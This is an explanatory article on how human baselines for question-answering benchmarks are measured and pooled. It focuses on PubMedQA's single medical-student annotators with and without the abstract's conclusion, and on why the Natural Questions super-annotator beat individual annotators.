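# Single-annotator human baselines on question-answering benchmarks

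## What is a human baseline on a question-answering benchmark?

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test meant for AI systems. Researchers publish it beside the models' scores so that readers can tell whether 78% on an unfamiliar set of questions is poor, ordinary or remarkable. The test is called a benchmark, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as a standardized suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. On a question-answering benchmark, the dataset is a list of questions, often accompanied by passages, pictures or video clips. The task is to pick an option, answer yes or no, or mark the words in the passage that contain the answer.

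Annotators are the people who answer a benchmark's questions, and they do two jobs. Some produce the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct (papers also call it ground truth or gold labels). Others, and sometimes the same people, take the test to produce the benchmark's published human score. That score measures agreement with the key, which can be wrong. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked through the keys of SuperGLUE, a well-known suite of language-understanding tasks. On a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who gives both the same label gets one wrong.

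Researchers often report model scores relative to a human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, charts each year's best model as a percentage of that baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. A different baseline would move every point on the chart even if the models stayed the same.

### From answers to a score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which an annotator's answer matches the key. It can overstate the ability of people (and models) when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, if the key has "yes" for eight of ten yes/no questions, someone who answers "yes" to all ten without reading them gets 80%.

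Precision and recall deal with one answer at a time. Precision for "no" is the share of the annotator's "no" answers that match the key. Recall for "no" is the share of the key's "no" questions that the annotator also answered "no". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

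Now take an annotator who gets all eight "yes" questions right, gets one "no" question right, and wrongly answers "yes" to the other.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8/9 = 88.9% | 8/8 = 100% | 94.1% |
| No | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 66.7% |

Accuracy is 90% and macro-F1 is 80.4%. If the one mistake had been on a "yes" question, accuracy would still be 90%, but macro-F1 would be 86.7%. The person who wrote "yes" ten times has an F1 of zero for "no", so their macro-F1 is only 44.4%. *PubMedQA* (2019), a benchmark of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, reports a similar gap for one person, who scored 78.0% accuracy and 72.2% macro-F1.

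(Papers also use "macro" for averages over topics. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on social understanding in videos, human accuracy is 85.27% over all 1,500 responses and 84.82% as an average over eight capabilities. That is a different calculation from macro-F1.)

### Three choices behind a human score

Even with the metric fixed, a human score depends on who answers, what they may see, how long they have, and how the researchers combine several people's answers.

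A human baseline can depend heavily on who answers the questions. For *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark on figures from cell-biology papers, three annotators with PhD-level training in the field answered the same 300 multiple-choice questions and scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%. The lowest scorer left 17 questions blank, which counted as wrong, but excluding them raises that score only to 58.7%. If the benchmark had used only one of these annotators, its baseline could have varied by up to 19 points depending on which one. The spread was much smaller in *PsycheMME*, where all five annotators scored between 84.33% and 86.67% on their 300 questions.

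Training also affects the baseline. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) reports three human scores for one benchmark, all from undergraduates in English programs: 81% before training, 90.2% after it (92.5% without one person who failed the follow-up test), and 96.73% during the formal annotation. The scores are not quite comparable, because the first is a majority vote on only 20 questions and the last compares the annotators' first-round answers with a final key developed from those same answers. Still, a reader's idea of how hard the questions are for people would depend on which score they saw.

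A human baseline also depends on which humans are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in experimental research, instead used 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. A model could easily outperform nearly everyone in the first group but do worse than most of the second.

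Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, response format and tools. In practice, the conditions people work under vary widely. According to Declerck and colleagues, the crowdworkers behind the first version of SQuAD, a reading test on Wikipedia paragraphs, were paid $9 an hour and advised to complete five questions in two minutes. The mathematicians in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* worked in teams and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Epoch AI still thinks it very possible that more time would have raised their scores substantially. In *PubMedQA*, the human score also depends on whether the annotator can see the conclusion of the research abstract.

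When a baseline uses several annotators, their results have to be combined. The simplest way is to average their scores. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) reports a mean of 68.5% for five people who answered questions about body movement in first-person video. Another way is to treat the group as an ensemble of annotators, in which a fixed rule turns their separate answers into one answer per question. The usual rule is a majority vote, which most of the SuperGLUE tasks use.

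A more generous option is the any-correct score, the share of questions that at least one person in the group gets right. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that two people scored 97% and 98% on a set of visual puzzles and together solved every one. *TasteVal* uses a similar method for graded work. Its expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, and the best attempts at different tasks can come from different people. Other rules fall in between, such as counting a question only if at least two people solved it. On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles, that rule gives 96%, while the average participant in the same human study scored 68.96%.

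*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It treats the mean as the normal summary of human performance. Developers who use a different measure have to justify it, unless they used the same measure for the model.

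### Why there is often only one annotator

Researchers use single-annotator baselines mostly because of cost. The five people in *SOMA* each answered all 1,632 questions, which took more than 450 hours in total, or about 90 hours per person, for short clips of everyday activity that need no professional knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) tested 407 members of the public on visual puzzles in 515 sessions and paid $115 to $150 per 90-minute session. Base pay must have totaled between $59,000 and $77,000, before the $5 bonus for each task a participant solved.

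Experts cost more per hour than other annotators, and there are fewer of them. In medicine, for example, the three clinical doctoral students in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) took around two minutes to analyze each question together with two responses, and the paper describes scaling up further as challenging even at that pace. The ten licensed physicians in *ProMedical* (2026), all with at least five years of clinical practice, needed about 30 minutes per item because each item included two candidate responses and a detailed scoring rubric to verify. Both groups were grading responses, so their times are only a rough guide to how long answering takes. A 500-question medical test would take one person about 17 hours at the students' pace and 250 hours at the physicians'. If five people each completed the test, the combined time would be about 83 or 1,250 hours.

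The answer key also takes priority in the budget, because a benchmark needs a key but can do without a human baseline. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts with graduate-level education spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality assurance, which left 449 questions, or over two hours per remaining question. They spent none of that time measuring how well a person would score.

Some teams use only one annotator. *PubMedQA* did so "due to limited resources", and much larger organizations still do. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a Microsoft project, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) report human scores of 78.6% on Word files, 68.3% on PowerPoint and 45.9% on Excel, with one annotator for each question. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether a second annotator would have agreed, and that the annotators were competent office users with no special training in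 the quantitative reasoning that many of the Excel questions need.

Having one annotator per question differs slightly from having one annotator for the whole test. With one per question, several people can split the questions, and the total score mixes their strengths and weaknesses. When one annotator answers the whole test, the human baseline is that particular person's score. Here, "single-annotator score" means the score of one person's answers, with no pooling.

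### Eight questions, three people

An invented example shows how far apart the different human scores can be. Three people, A, B and C, answer the same eight yes/no questions. A misses questions 5 and 6, B misses 3, 4 and 8, and C misses 1, 2 and 8.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 62.5% |
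| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 62.5% |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 87.5% |
| Any correct | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% |

The three people score 66.7% on average (16 right answers out of 24), and the best scores 75%. The majority vote scores 87.5% because only one person is wrong on each of questions 1 to 6, and the other two outvote them. On question 8, B and C are both wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one and outvote A.

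The any-correct score is 100%, because every question was answered correctly by at least one person. But getting that score with a single set of answers would require knowing when to side with A against the other two (question 8) and when to side with the other two against A (questions 5 and 6), which no voting rule is guaranteed to get right. Guessing can also inflate the any-correct score on yes/no questions. Three people tossing coins would, on average, have at least one right answer on 87.5% of questions, the same score as the majority vote of A, B and C.

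Suppose a model gets six of the eight questions right. Whether it is above, at or below human level depends on the choice of baseline. On the AI Index's scale, it scores 112.5% of the human baseline if the baseline is the average person's score, 100% if it is the best person's score, 86% if it is the majority-vote score, and 75% if it is the any-correct score.

The eight teams in the FrontierMath competition scored between 13% and 26%, with an average of 19%. Together, they solved about 35% of the problems, counting each problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium scored 22%, which was above the teams' average but below the best team's score and well below the combined score. Epoch AI calls the definition of "human baseline" somewhat ambiguous, and suggests that the right figure for the competition lies between the average and the combined score, at around 20–30%.

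Epoch AI had eight teams. A benchmark with only one of A, B and C would publish 75% or 62.5%, and readers couldn't tell whether that annotator was the strongest of the three or one of the two weaker ones. *PubMedQA* presents its single-annotator scores as "the lower bounds of human performance" because an ensemble had done better than one annotator on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. That claim about how one person's score relates to other ways of scoring people needs checking. If a benchmark has only one annotator's score, does it represent the average person's score, the best person's, the majority vote or the any-correct score?

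## How did PubMedQA measure human performance with and without the conclusion in view?

The questions in *PubMedQA* are the titles of biomedical papers. Its team found about 760,000 articles with questions as titles on PubMed, a search engine that then covered more than 25 million biomedical articles. Around 120,000 of those had a structured abstract, which is a summary divided into parts such as "Methods", "Results" and "Conclusions". In such a paper, the same researchers wrote both the question in the title and the answer in the conclusion. The *PubMedQA* team then had to reduce each answer to "yes", "no" or "maybe".

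One of the titles is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can follow this heart operation. The abstract describes 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of the patients on statins and 33% of the others (p = 0.005). A difference this large would be very unlikely if statins had no effect. The conclusion is that statins seem to reduce atrial fibrillation, and the answer key has "yes".

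Someone who can read that conclusion only has to match "seems to reduce" with "yes". Someone who can't has to get there from the 16%, the 33% and the p-value. *PubMedQA* has a human score for each situation. In its reasoning-free setting the annotator sees the conclusion, and in its reasoning-required setting the annotator doesn't. (The names describe what is on the page. A model in the reasoning-free setting can still write out as much reasoning as it likes.)

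### Two medical students and a thousand questions

Both annotators were M.D. candidates, so they were still training to be doctors. Each had the same role throughout. One always saw the question, the abstract and the conclusion. The other always saw the question and the abstract with the conclusion cut out. For each randomly chosen paper, the procedure went like this:

1. If "yes", "no" or "maybe" can't answer the title, discard it.
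2. The annotator with the conclusion picks a label.
3. The annotator without the conclusion picks a label.
4. If the two labels match, that label goes into the answer key.
5. If they differ, the annotators discuss the question, and the label they agree on goes into the key.
6. If they still can't agree, discard the question.

Step 1 removed 1,091 of the 2,173 titles, about half, including one that offers a choice between two options by asking whether a kind of medical placement is "Productive or futile?" That left 1,082 usable questions for a final set of 1,000, so the annotators may have failed to agree on as many as 82 of them, or 7.6%. *PubMedQA* doesn't give the actual number. Any question removed at step 6 was probably among the least clear, so removing it made the benchmark a little easier for people and models.

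The team set aside 500 of the 1,000 questions as the test set and measured human performance by comparing the labels from steps 2 and 3 with the finished key. It didn't run a separate human test. The table shows how this works for some possible cases.

| With the conclusion | Without it | Outcome of discussion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none needed | Both are right |
| yes | no | yes | Only the annotator with the conclusion is right |
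| maybe | no | no | Only the annotator without the conclusion is right |
| yes | no | maybe | Both are wrong |
| no | maybe | no agreement | The question is gone and counts for neither |

When the two annotators' labels match, both are counted as correct, even if they made the same mistake. *PubMedQA* estimates how often that happens from their error rates, which were 9.6% for the annotator who saw the conclusion and 22% for the other. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2.1% of questions. There are two wrong labels to choose from, so they should pick the same one about half the time, which leaves a wrong answer in the key for roughly 1% of questions. *PubMedQA* describes this as how low the rate "could be", and the true rate may be higher. The two error rates come from comparing each annotator with the key, so they exclude every mistake the annotators shared. A confusingly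 written abstract could also mislead both annotators, so their errors may not be independent.

### The two scores and the "lower bounds" claim

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with the conclusion (reasoning-free) | 90.4% | 84.2% | 452 |
| Annotator without it (reasoning-required) | 78.0% | 72.2% | 390 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 55.2% | 23.7% | 276 |

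The bottom row shows the score someone could get by answering "yes" to every question without reading anything, since "yes" is correct for more than half of them. The annotator who did not see the conclusion got 114 more questions right than this baseline.

*PubMedQA* calls both human scores, 90.4% and 78.0%, "lower bounds". The only support for this claim is an analogy with the result from Natural Questions, because the team never tried an ensemble on its own questions.

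The paper's results tables label the human score "Human (single)", but the official PubMedQA leaderboard, which covers only the reasoning-required setting, lists 78.0% and 72.2% as "Human Performance", with no mention of a single annotator or a lower bound. In *PubMed Reasoner*, Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026) reverse the lower-bound claim, calling the same 78.0% "an approximate upper bound for model performance", although models on the leaderboard had been passing it since 2022. They also refer to "human experts", although the score belongs to one medical student.

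### Turning a conclusion into a label

The annotator got 9.6% of the questions wrong even with the conclusion in view. The task in this setting is close to paraphrase, but it can still lead to errors because the annotator has to reduce a sentence or two of careful scientific prose (about 43 words on average) to "yes", "no" or "maybe".

*PubMedQA* points out that "maybe" could, strictly speaking, be the answer to most research questions, because a treatment nearly always works under some conditions and not under others. To keep the task from becoming trivial, its annotation criteria tie the answer to the study. The answer is "yes" if patients on a drug did significantly better than the control group, even though the drug won't help every patient, and "no" if there was no significant difference. "Maybe" applies when a paper discusses conditions under which the answer is yes and others under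 which it is no. It also applies when a question covers several things at once, such as whether patients with disease A, B or C benefit from a drug, and the answer is yes for some and no for others.

A "maybe" label means that the answer depends on a condition, not that the researchers are unsure. Three invented conclusions illustrate this. "The drug appears to reduce pain, but larger trials are needed" should get a "yes", because the hedge isn't a condition. "The drug reduced pain in adults but not in children" should get a "maybe". "The drug may be useful in selected patients" is harder, because it could be a hedge or a claim that the drug works for some patients and fails for others. Two careful people could read the criteria and label that sentence differently.

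The published scores suggest that most of the errors involved "maybe". The annotator with the conclusion made 48 errors on the test set. About 11% of all the labeled questions have "maybe" in the key. If the 500 test questions have the same mix, 55 are "maybe", 276 are "yes" and 169 are "no". If all 48 errors had been mix-ups between "yes" and "no", macro-F1 would have been about 92%. It was 84.2%, and errors on a rare label lower macro-F1 more than errors on a common one. At least 25 of the 48 errors must have had "maybe" either in the key or as the annotator's choice. If the annotator used each label about as often as the key does, the number is between 34 and 40, or about three quarters of the errors.

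There is another sign that the conclusion often didn't settle the matter. Since matching labels always count as right, every error in either setting comes from a question on which the annotators disagreed. If they were never both wrong on the same question, they disagreed on 158 of the 500. In 110 of those cases they ended up with the label chosen by the annotator who had seen the conclusion. In the other 48, or 30%, they went with the annotator who hadn't. (If they sometimes settled on a third label, there were fewer disagreements, but at least 110.)

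The 90.4% therefore mostly measures how reliably one person applies the labeling rules to a conclusion written by someone else, and it reflects very little medical knowledge. A model may score below 100% in this setting because it misreads the conclusion or because its threshold for "maybe" differs slightly from the two students'.

### Working from the results

The annotator without the conclusion applied the same labeling rules but first had to work out what the study had found. To see what this involves, the team examined 200 of the labeled questions. In 57.5% of them, the annotator has to compare groups, as in the statin study. Most of the others require interpreting figures for a single group or for subgroups. Nearly all of the 200 questions (96.5%) involve numbers.

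Answering often takes less inference than the name "reasoning-required" suggests. In 75.5% of the sample, the abstract already interprets the numbers in words. The statin abstract, for example, gives the figures 16% and 33% but also describes the problem as "significantly lower" in the statin group. A reader who understands that phrase and the question can answer "yes" without knowing what a p-value is. In another 21% of the sample, the abstract gives the numbers without interpreting them. One example compares deaths within 30 days of treatment, at 12.4% for patients under 70 and 22% for those over 70, and the reader must work out what that implies for the question in the title.

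Other questions require the reader to infer what causes a process from the effect of a treatment. In a sample record from *PubMedQA*, the title question is whether mitochondria play a role when the lace plant kills some of its own leaf cells, which is how its leaves get their holes. The abstract, without its conclusion, reports that leaves treated with a drug that acts on mitochondria had significantly fewer holes than untreated ones. To answer "yes", as both annotators did, the reader has to infer from this difference that mitochondria play a role.

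(The word "reasoning" has a different meaning in some newer work. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained a classifier to separate questions that need multi-step reasoning from questions that mainly need recall. Across 11 biomedical benchmarks, including this one, it put only 32.8% of questions in the reasoning group. That is a judgment about the kind of thinking a question calls for. The 2019 setting names only record whether the conclusion was visible.)

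The same calculation as before gives an idea of which errors appear when the conclusion is hidden. The annotator who could not see the conclusion made 110 errors, 62 more than the one who could. If both used each of the three labels about as often as it appears in the answer key, the errors divide roughly as follows.

| | Errors involving "maybe" | "Yes" and "no" confused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
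| With the conclusion | 34–40 | 8–14 | 48 |
| Without it | 43–50 | 60–67 | 110 |

On these estimates, errors involving "maybe" are only slightly more common without the conclusion than with it, and most of the additional errors are reversals between "yes" and "no". One would expect this if hiding the conclusion makes it harder to tell what a study found but leaves the labeling rules as unclear as before. The estimates depend on the assumption about label use, though. An annotator who can't see the conclusion might well choose "maybe" to be safe, or avoid it, which would change the split between the two kinds of error.

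Some of the reversals may also come from lack of practice. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) describes a related task, in which doctors read trial reports and recorded what the results showed about a treatment. Three doctors first answered 93 prompts. Their agreement was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers called this poor, gave each doctor individual feedback on systematic problems, and let them revise their answers, which raised agreement to 0.84. On 113 new prompts, it was 0.75. The doctors can't have learned much medicine between the rounds, so they must have improved by learning how to do the task.

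The two medical students' agreement was probably close to the doctors' initial agreement. The students agreed on between 68.4% and 78% of the test questions, depending on how often both were wrong, which is about 0.44 to 0.61 after the same correction for chance. The comparison is loose, because the students saw different material and the calculation leaves out any questions they discarded after failing to agree. But *PubMedQA* doesn't describe a practice round with feedback, and the trial-report study suggests that one could have raised the 78.0% without changing what the annotator knew.

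### How much of the gap is due to the conclusion?

Accuracy is 12.4 points higher with the conclusion than without it. The natural reading is that the conclusion is worth 12.4 points to a person. However, a different person produced each score, so the gap is really the sum of two things:

gap = effect of seeing the conclusion + difference between the two people

The second part could be large. On OmniVCBench, for example, the three similarly qualified annotators scored up to 19 points apart. Nobody knows how the two medical students would have compared under the same conditions. If the one who saw the conclusions was 4 points better at this kind of task, seeing them added 8.4 points, or 16.4 if that student was 4 points worse.

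The random selection of questions also adds some uncertainty. With 500 questions and up to 158 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 17 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in which papers ended up in the test set. More questions would have narrowed that interval, but they would not have separated the effect of the annotators from the effect of the settings.

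The two students could have swapped roles halfway through, which would have separated the effect of seeing the conclusion from the difference between annotators without any extra labeling. Each student would then have labeled 500 questions with the conclusion and 500 without it. Because both would have contributed equally to each setting, any general difference in their ability would have canceled out when the two scores were compared. However, each score would have been an average of two people's performance instead of a measure of one person's.

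Model scores provide some indirect evidence, since a researcher can train the same model for both settings. The best model in *PubMedQA* was BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles. It scored 80.8% with the conclusion and 68.1% without it, a gap of 12.7 points, which is very close to the human gap.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the 68.1% came from longer training with additional data. The table below uses the paper's results for a training schedule that was the same in both settings. Each model learned first from a large set of automatically generated questions and then from the questions that the students had labeled. BiLSTM and ESIM are older kinds of neural network, and the last row is a simple classifier that mainly uses weighted word counts.

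| | With the conclusion | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (a different one in each setting) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 12.4 |
| BioBERT | 80.8% | 66.9% | 13.9 |
| ESIM with biomedical word representations | 74.1% | 62.0% | 12.1 |
| BiLSTM | 71.5% | 58.4% | 13.0 |
| Word counts | 54.4% | 57.5% | −3.0 |

All three neural networks scored between 12 and 14 points higher with the conclusion than without it. The word-count classifier did not improve, and with the conclusion it did slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. That makes sense if the benefit comes from understanding the conclusion, which a classifier can't do by counting words.

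This makes it more plausible that the conclusion accounts for much of the human gap, but it doesn't show how much. In the reasoning-free setting, the annotator saw both the abstract and the conclusion, while the models saw the conclusion in place of the abstract. The same gap in points is also a larger share of the errors when accuracy is higher. BioBERT made about 42% fewer errors with the conclusion, while the student who had it made 56% fewer than the student who didn't. People may make better use of a conclusion than a 2019 language model did, or that student may have been the more careful of the two.

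### Matching a model to a human score

The right human score for a model depends on what the model sees.

| What the model sees | Human score to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The question and the full abstract, with its conclusion | 90.4% (84.2% macro-F1) |
| The question and the abstract without its conclusion | 78.0% (72.2% macro-F1) |
| The question alone | None |

Mixing up the first two rows can make a model appear to beat human performance when it fell well short. BioBERT scored 80.8% with the conclusion in view, almost 10 points below the student who also saw it. Compared with the 78.0% of the student who didn't, BioBERT would seem to have beaten human performance, even though the 2019 paper described people as far ahead.

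That mistake is easy to avoid when the benchmark supplies the text, but much harder when the model can search. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, removed the abstracts from the 500 test questions and gave models only the titles. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, scored 39.6%, well below the 55.2% for always answering "yes", and none of the six models tested scored above 55.8%. With results from a search of medical texts, GPT-4's score rose to 70.6%.

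Each question is the title of the paper that answers it, so the source abstract is unusually easy to find. When Xiong and colleagues searched PubMed abstracts, the source abstract was the top result for 79.6% of the questions. Their collection stores each abstract as a single piece, so the search would normally return the conclusion too. A model that starts with only the question and uses this kind of search therefore ends up, most of the time, in something like the reasoning-free setting.

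Zhang and colleagues compare a system that searches PubMed with the 78.0% human score. The system writes and refines queries, and reads the articles it finds in batches until it has enough evidence. The search is limited to the years the dataset covers, a range that includes the source papers. The system scored 78.32%, which they report as slightly better than human experts, but the margin is less than two questions out of 500. More importantly, the student who scored 78.0% had no search engine and could not see the conclusion. With access to PubMed, the student could have pasted in the title, opened the paper and read the answer. No one has measured how well people do under those conditions, but 90.4% is probably a better guess than 78.0%.

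There is no human score to compare with that of a model that has only the question and no search, and it isn't obvious what such a score would mean. The answer key records what a particular study found, and under the annotation criteria the answer explicitly depends on that context. A cardiologist who knew of several large trials in which statins did nothing for the heartbeat problem would answer "no" to the question alone, and would be marked wrong because a study of 221 patients at one hospital pointed to "yes". A low score on the question alone may therefore reflect ignorance of medicine, or knowledge of the wider literature combined with bad luck about which paper the question came from. Always answering "yes" is still a useful comparison, and only one of the six models that Xiong and colleagues tested without search beat it, by 0.6 points.

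### What the released data can settle

Much of this can be checked because the labels are public. The *PubMedQA* repository contains the 1,000 labeled questions and a script that recomputes the human scores. According to TensorFlow's *pubmed qa* catalog page, each question comes with the label chosen with the conclusion in view, the label chosen without it, and the final answer. Anyone with the files can replace the estimates above with exact numbers and count how many errors involve "maybe", how often both annotators were wrong, and whose label matched the final answer when they disagreed.

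Neither student worked in the other's role, so the files can't show whether a difference in their answers came from the person or the setting. They also can't show how a third or fourth annotator would have answered. Finding out would require new annotators to answer the same 500 questions with the conclusions hidden, and no such re-annotation appears to have been published. For now, the only evidence that a group would score above 78.0% on these questions is that a group did better than one person on Natural Questions.

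## Why did pooled annotators beat single ones on Natural Questions?

The questions in Natural Questions are searches that several people typed into Google within a short period, such as "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo". An annotator's job, as Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues describe it in *Natural Questions* (2019), is to look for the answer on one Wikipedia page from the top five search results. A page that ranks well in a search doesn't always answer the question, so the annotator can also respond that there is no answer. The work has three steps:

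1. Read the question alone and decide whether it is a clear request for facts. If it isn't, stop.
2. Select the long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page with enough information to answer the question. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Mark the short answer inside the long one. It is usually a name or a brief phrase, but it can also be "yes" or "no", and some long answers have no short answer.

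For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the long answer is a paragraph that defines airplane mode and the short answer is "no". A pool of about 50 annotators spent an average of 80 seconds on each question. They gave a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%.

Two careful annotators may disagree about whether the page answers the question, which passage answers it best, or which words in the passage are the answer.

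### Twenty-five annotators on the same question

To measure this disagreement, the team drew 139 long answers at random from those that annotators had given. Four experts graded each one and settled their differences by discussion. (They were four of the paper's authors, and they had written the annotators' guidelines.) They used three grades:

- Correct: the answer is right beyond a reasonable doubt.
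- Correct but debatable: a reasonable person could be satisfied with the answer, but a reasonable person could also doubt it.
- Wrong: there is no convincing evidence that the answer is right.

One debatable answer was to the question "who was the first person to see earth from space". The annotator picked a passage that describes Yuri Gagarin as the first human in outer space. The experts thought Gagarin was probably also the first to see the Earth from space, but they couldn't be certain that his spacecraft had a window.

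The experts repeated the exercise for short answers.

| Experts' grade | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

The team then had 24 more people annotate each question, for a total of 25 annotations. When more than 80% of the annotators gave a long answer, the experts had nearly always accepted the long answer they graded. When fewer than 20% did, the graded answer was usually wrong. Between 20% and 80%, most of the disagreement was over debatable answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues print four of the questions with their counts.

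| Question | Experts' grade for one long answer | Annotators who gave any long answer | Annotators who gave that one |
|---|---|---|---|
| who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo | Correct | 23 of 25 | 21 |
| when are hops added to the brewing process | Debatable | 13 of 25 | 4 |
| what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz | Wrong | 9 of 25 | 6 |
| what does the word china mean in chinese | Debatable | 6 of 25 | 3 |

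The experts considered an annotator justified in either giving or withholding a debatable answer. So on the hops question, neither the 13 people who answered nor the 12 who didn't were necessarily wrong.

The sample is small, and the way the team drew it matters. Every question in it had at least one annotator who gave an answer, and a question that 80% of annotators would answer was twice as likely to get in as one that 40% would answer. Questions that everyone agrees the page doesn't answer are missing altogether, although they must be common in a benchmark where half of the responses are "no answer". (The paper's abstract mentions 302 examples with 25 annotations, which probably includes a separate sample for short answers.)

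Annotators who do answer mostly choose the same passage. The most popular long answer on each question accounts for 83% of the long answers, and the two most popular for 96%. Short answers vary more, and the most popular one accounts for only 64%. For the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", six people marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six chose more precise phrases, such as one that traces the blood through a valve and into the pulmonary arteries. The remaining five decided that the page had no adequate short answer.

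### The scoring rule and the super-annotator

For each question in its development and test sets, Natural Questions uses five annotations as the answer key, each from a different person in the same pool. If at least two of them gave an answer, a system is right only if its answer matches one of theirs. Otherwise, the system is right only if it responds that there is no answer.

This rule accepts any of up to five annotators' answers, but it is stricter about whether a system should answer at all. If two of the five annotators gave an answer, "no answer" is marked wrong, even though the other three chose it.

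To see how well people could do under this rule, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set aside 5 of the 25 annotations as the key and built a super-annotator from the other 20. If fewer than 8 of the 20 gave an answer, the super-annotator's response was "no answer". Otherwise it was the most popular answer. The team also scored a single annotator the same way.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
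| Long answer, one annotator | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Long answer, super-annotator | 90.0% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Short answer, one annotator | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Short answer, super-annotator | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

Here precision covers the answers given and recall covers the questions that needed one, so correct "no answer" responses don't count toward either.

Pooling added 13.8 points of F1 for long answers and 18.2 for short ones. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. The recall of 67.6%, for example, has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. But single and pooled annotators were scored on the same questions, and a 17-point gap in recall is unlikely to be due to chance.

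### Predicting what other people will say

The super-annotator did better partly because 20 people make fewer mistakes than one, but it would have an advantage even if nobody ever made a mistake.

Take a debatable question that 40% of annotators would answer, all with the same passage, while the other 60% would say that the page has no answer. If p is the share who would answer, the chance that at least two of the five people behind the key did so is

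1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The second term is the chance that none of them answered, and the third is the chance that exactly one did. For p = 0.4 the result is 66.3%, which is how often a system that always answers such questions is right. An annotator picked at random answers 40% of the time and is right in 66.3% of those cases. The annotator declines the other 60% of the time and is right in 33.7% of those cases, which makes the annotator right 46.7% of the time overall.

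The system that always answers scores almost 20 points higher than the annotator without any more information about the question. It needs only information about how people tend to respond and how the scoring works. The same calculation gives the following results for other values of p.

| Annotators who would answer | Chance that an answer is right | Accuracy of one random annotator | Accuracy of always giving the better response |
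|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | 83.5% | 91.9% (no answer) |
| 20% | 26.3% | 64.2% | 73.7% (no answer) |
| 30% | 47.2% | 51.1% | 52.8% (no answer) |
| 40% | 66.3% | 46.7% | 66.3% (answer) |
| 60% | 91.3% | 58.3% | 91.3% (answer) |
| 80% | 99.3% | 79.6% | 99.3% (answer) |

The largest gain in the table, 33 points, is where 60% of annotators give an answer. The other 40% decline to answer, and the scoring rule counts nearly all of them as wrong. This helps explain why a single annotator's recall is so much lower than their precision, and why pooling raised recall more than precision.

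Answering becomes the better choice when p passes about 0.314, where the formula gives exactly one half. Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive this threshold for the simple case in which everyone who answers gives the same answer. Because the threshold is well below one half, an ordinary majority vote would be a poor strategy for questions with p between 0.314 and 0.5. At p = 0.4, a large group that voted on whether to answer would decline and be right only 33.7% of the time, which is worse than copying one random member.

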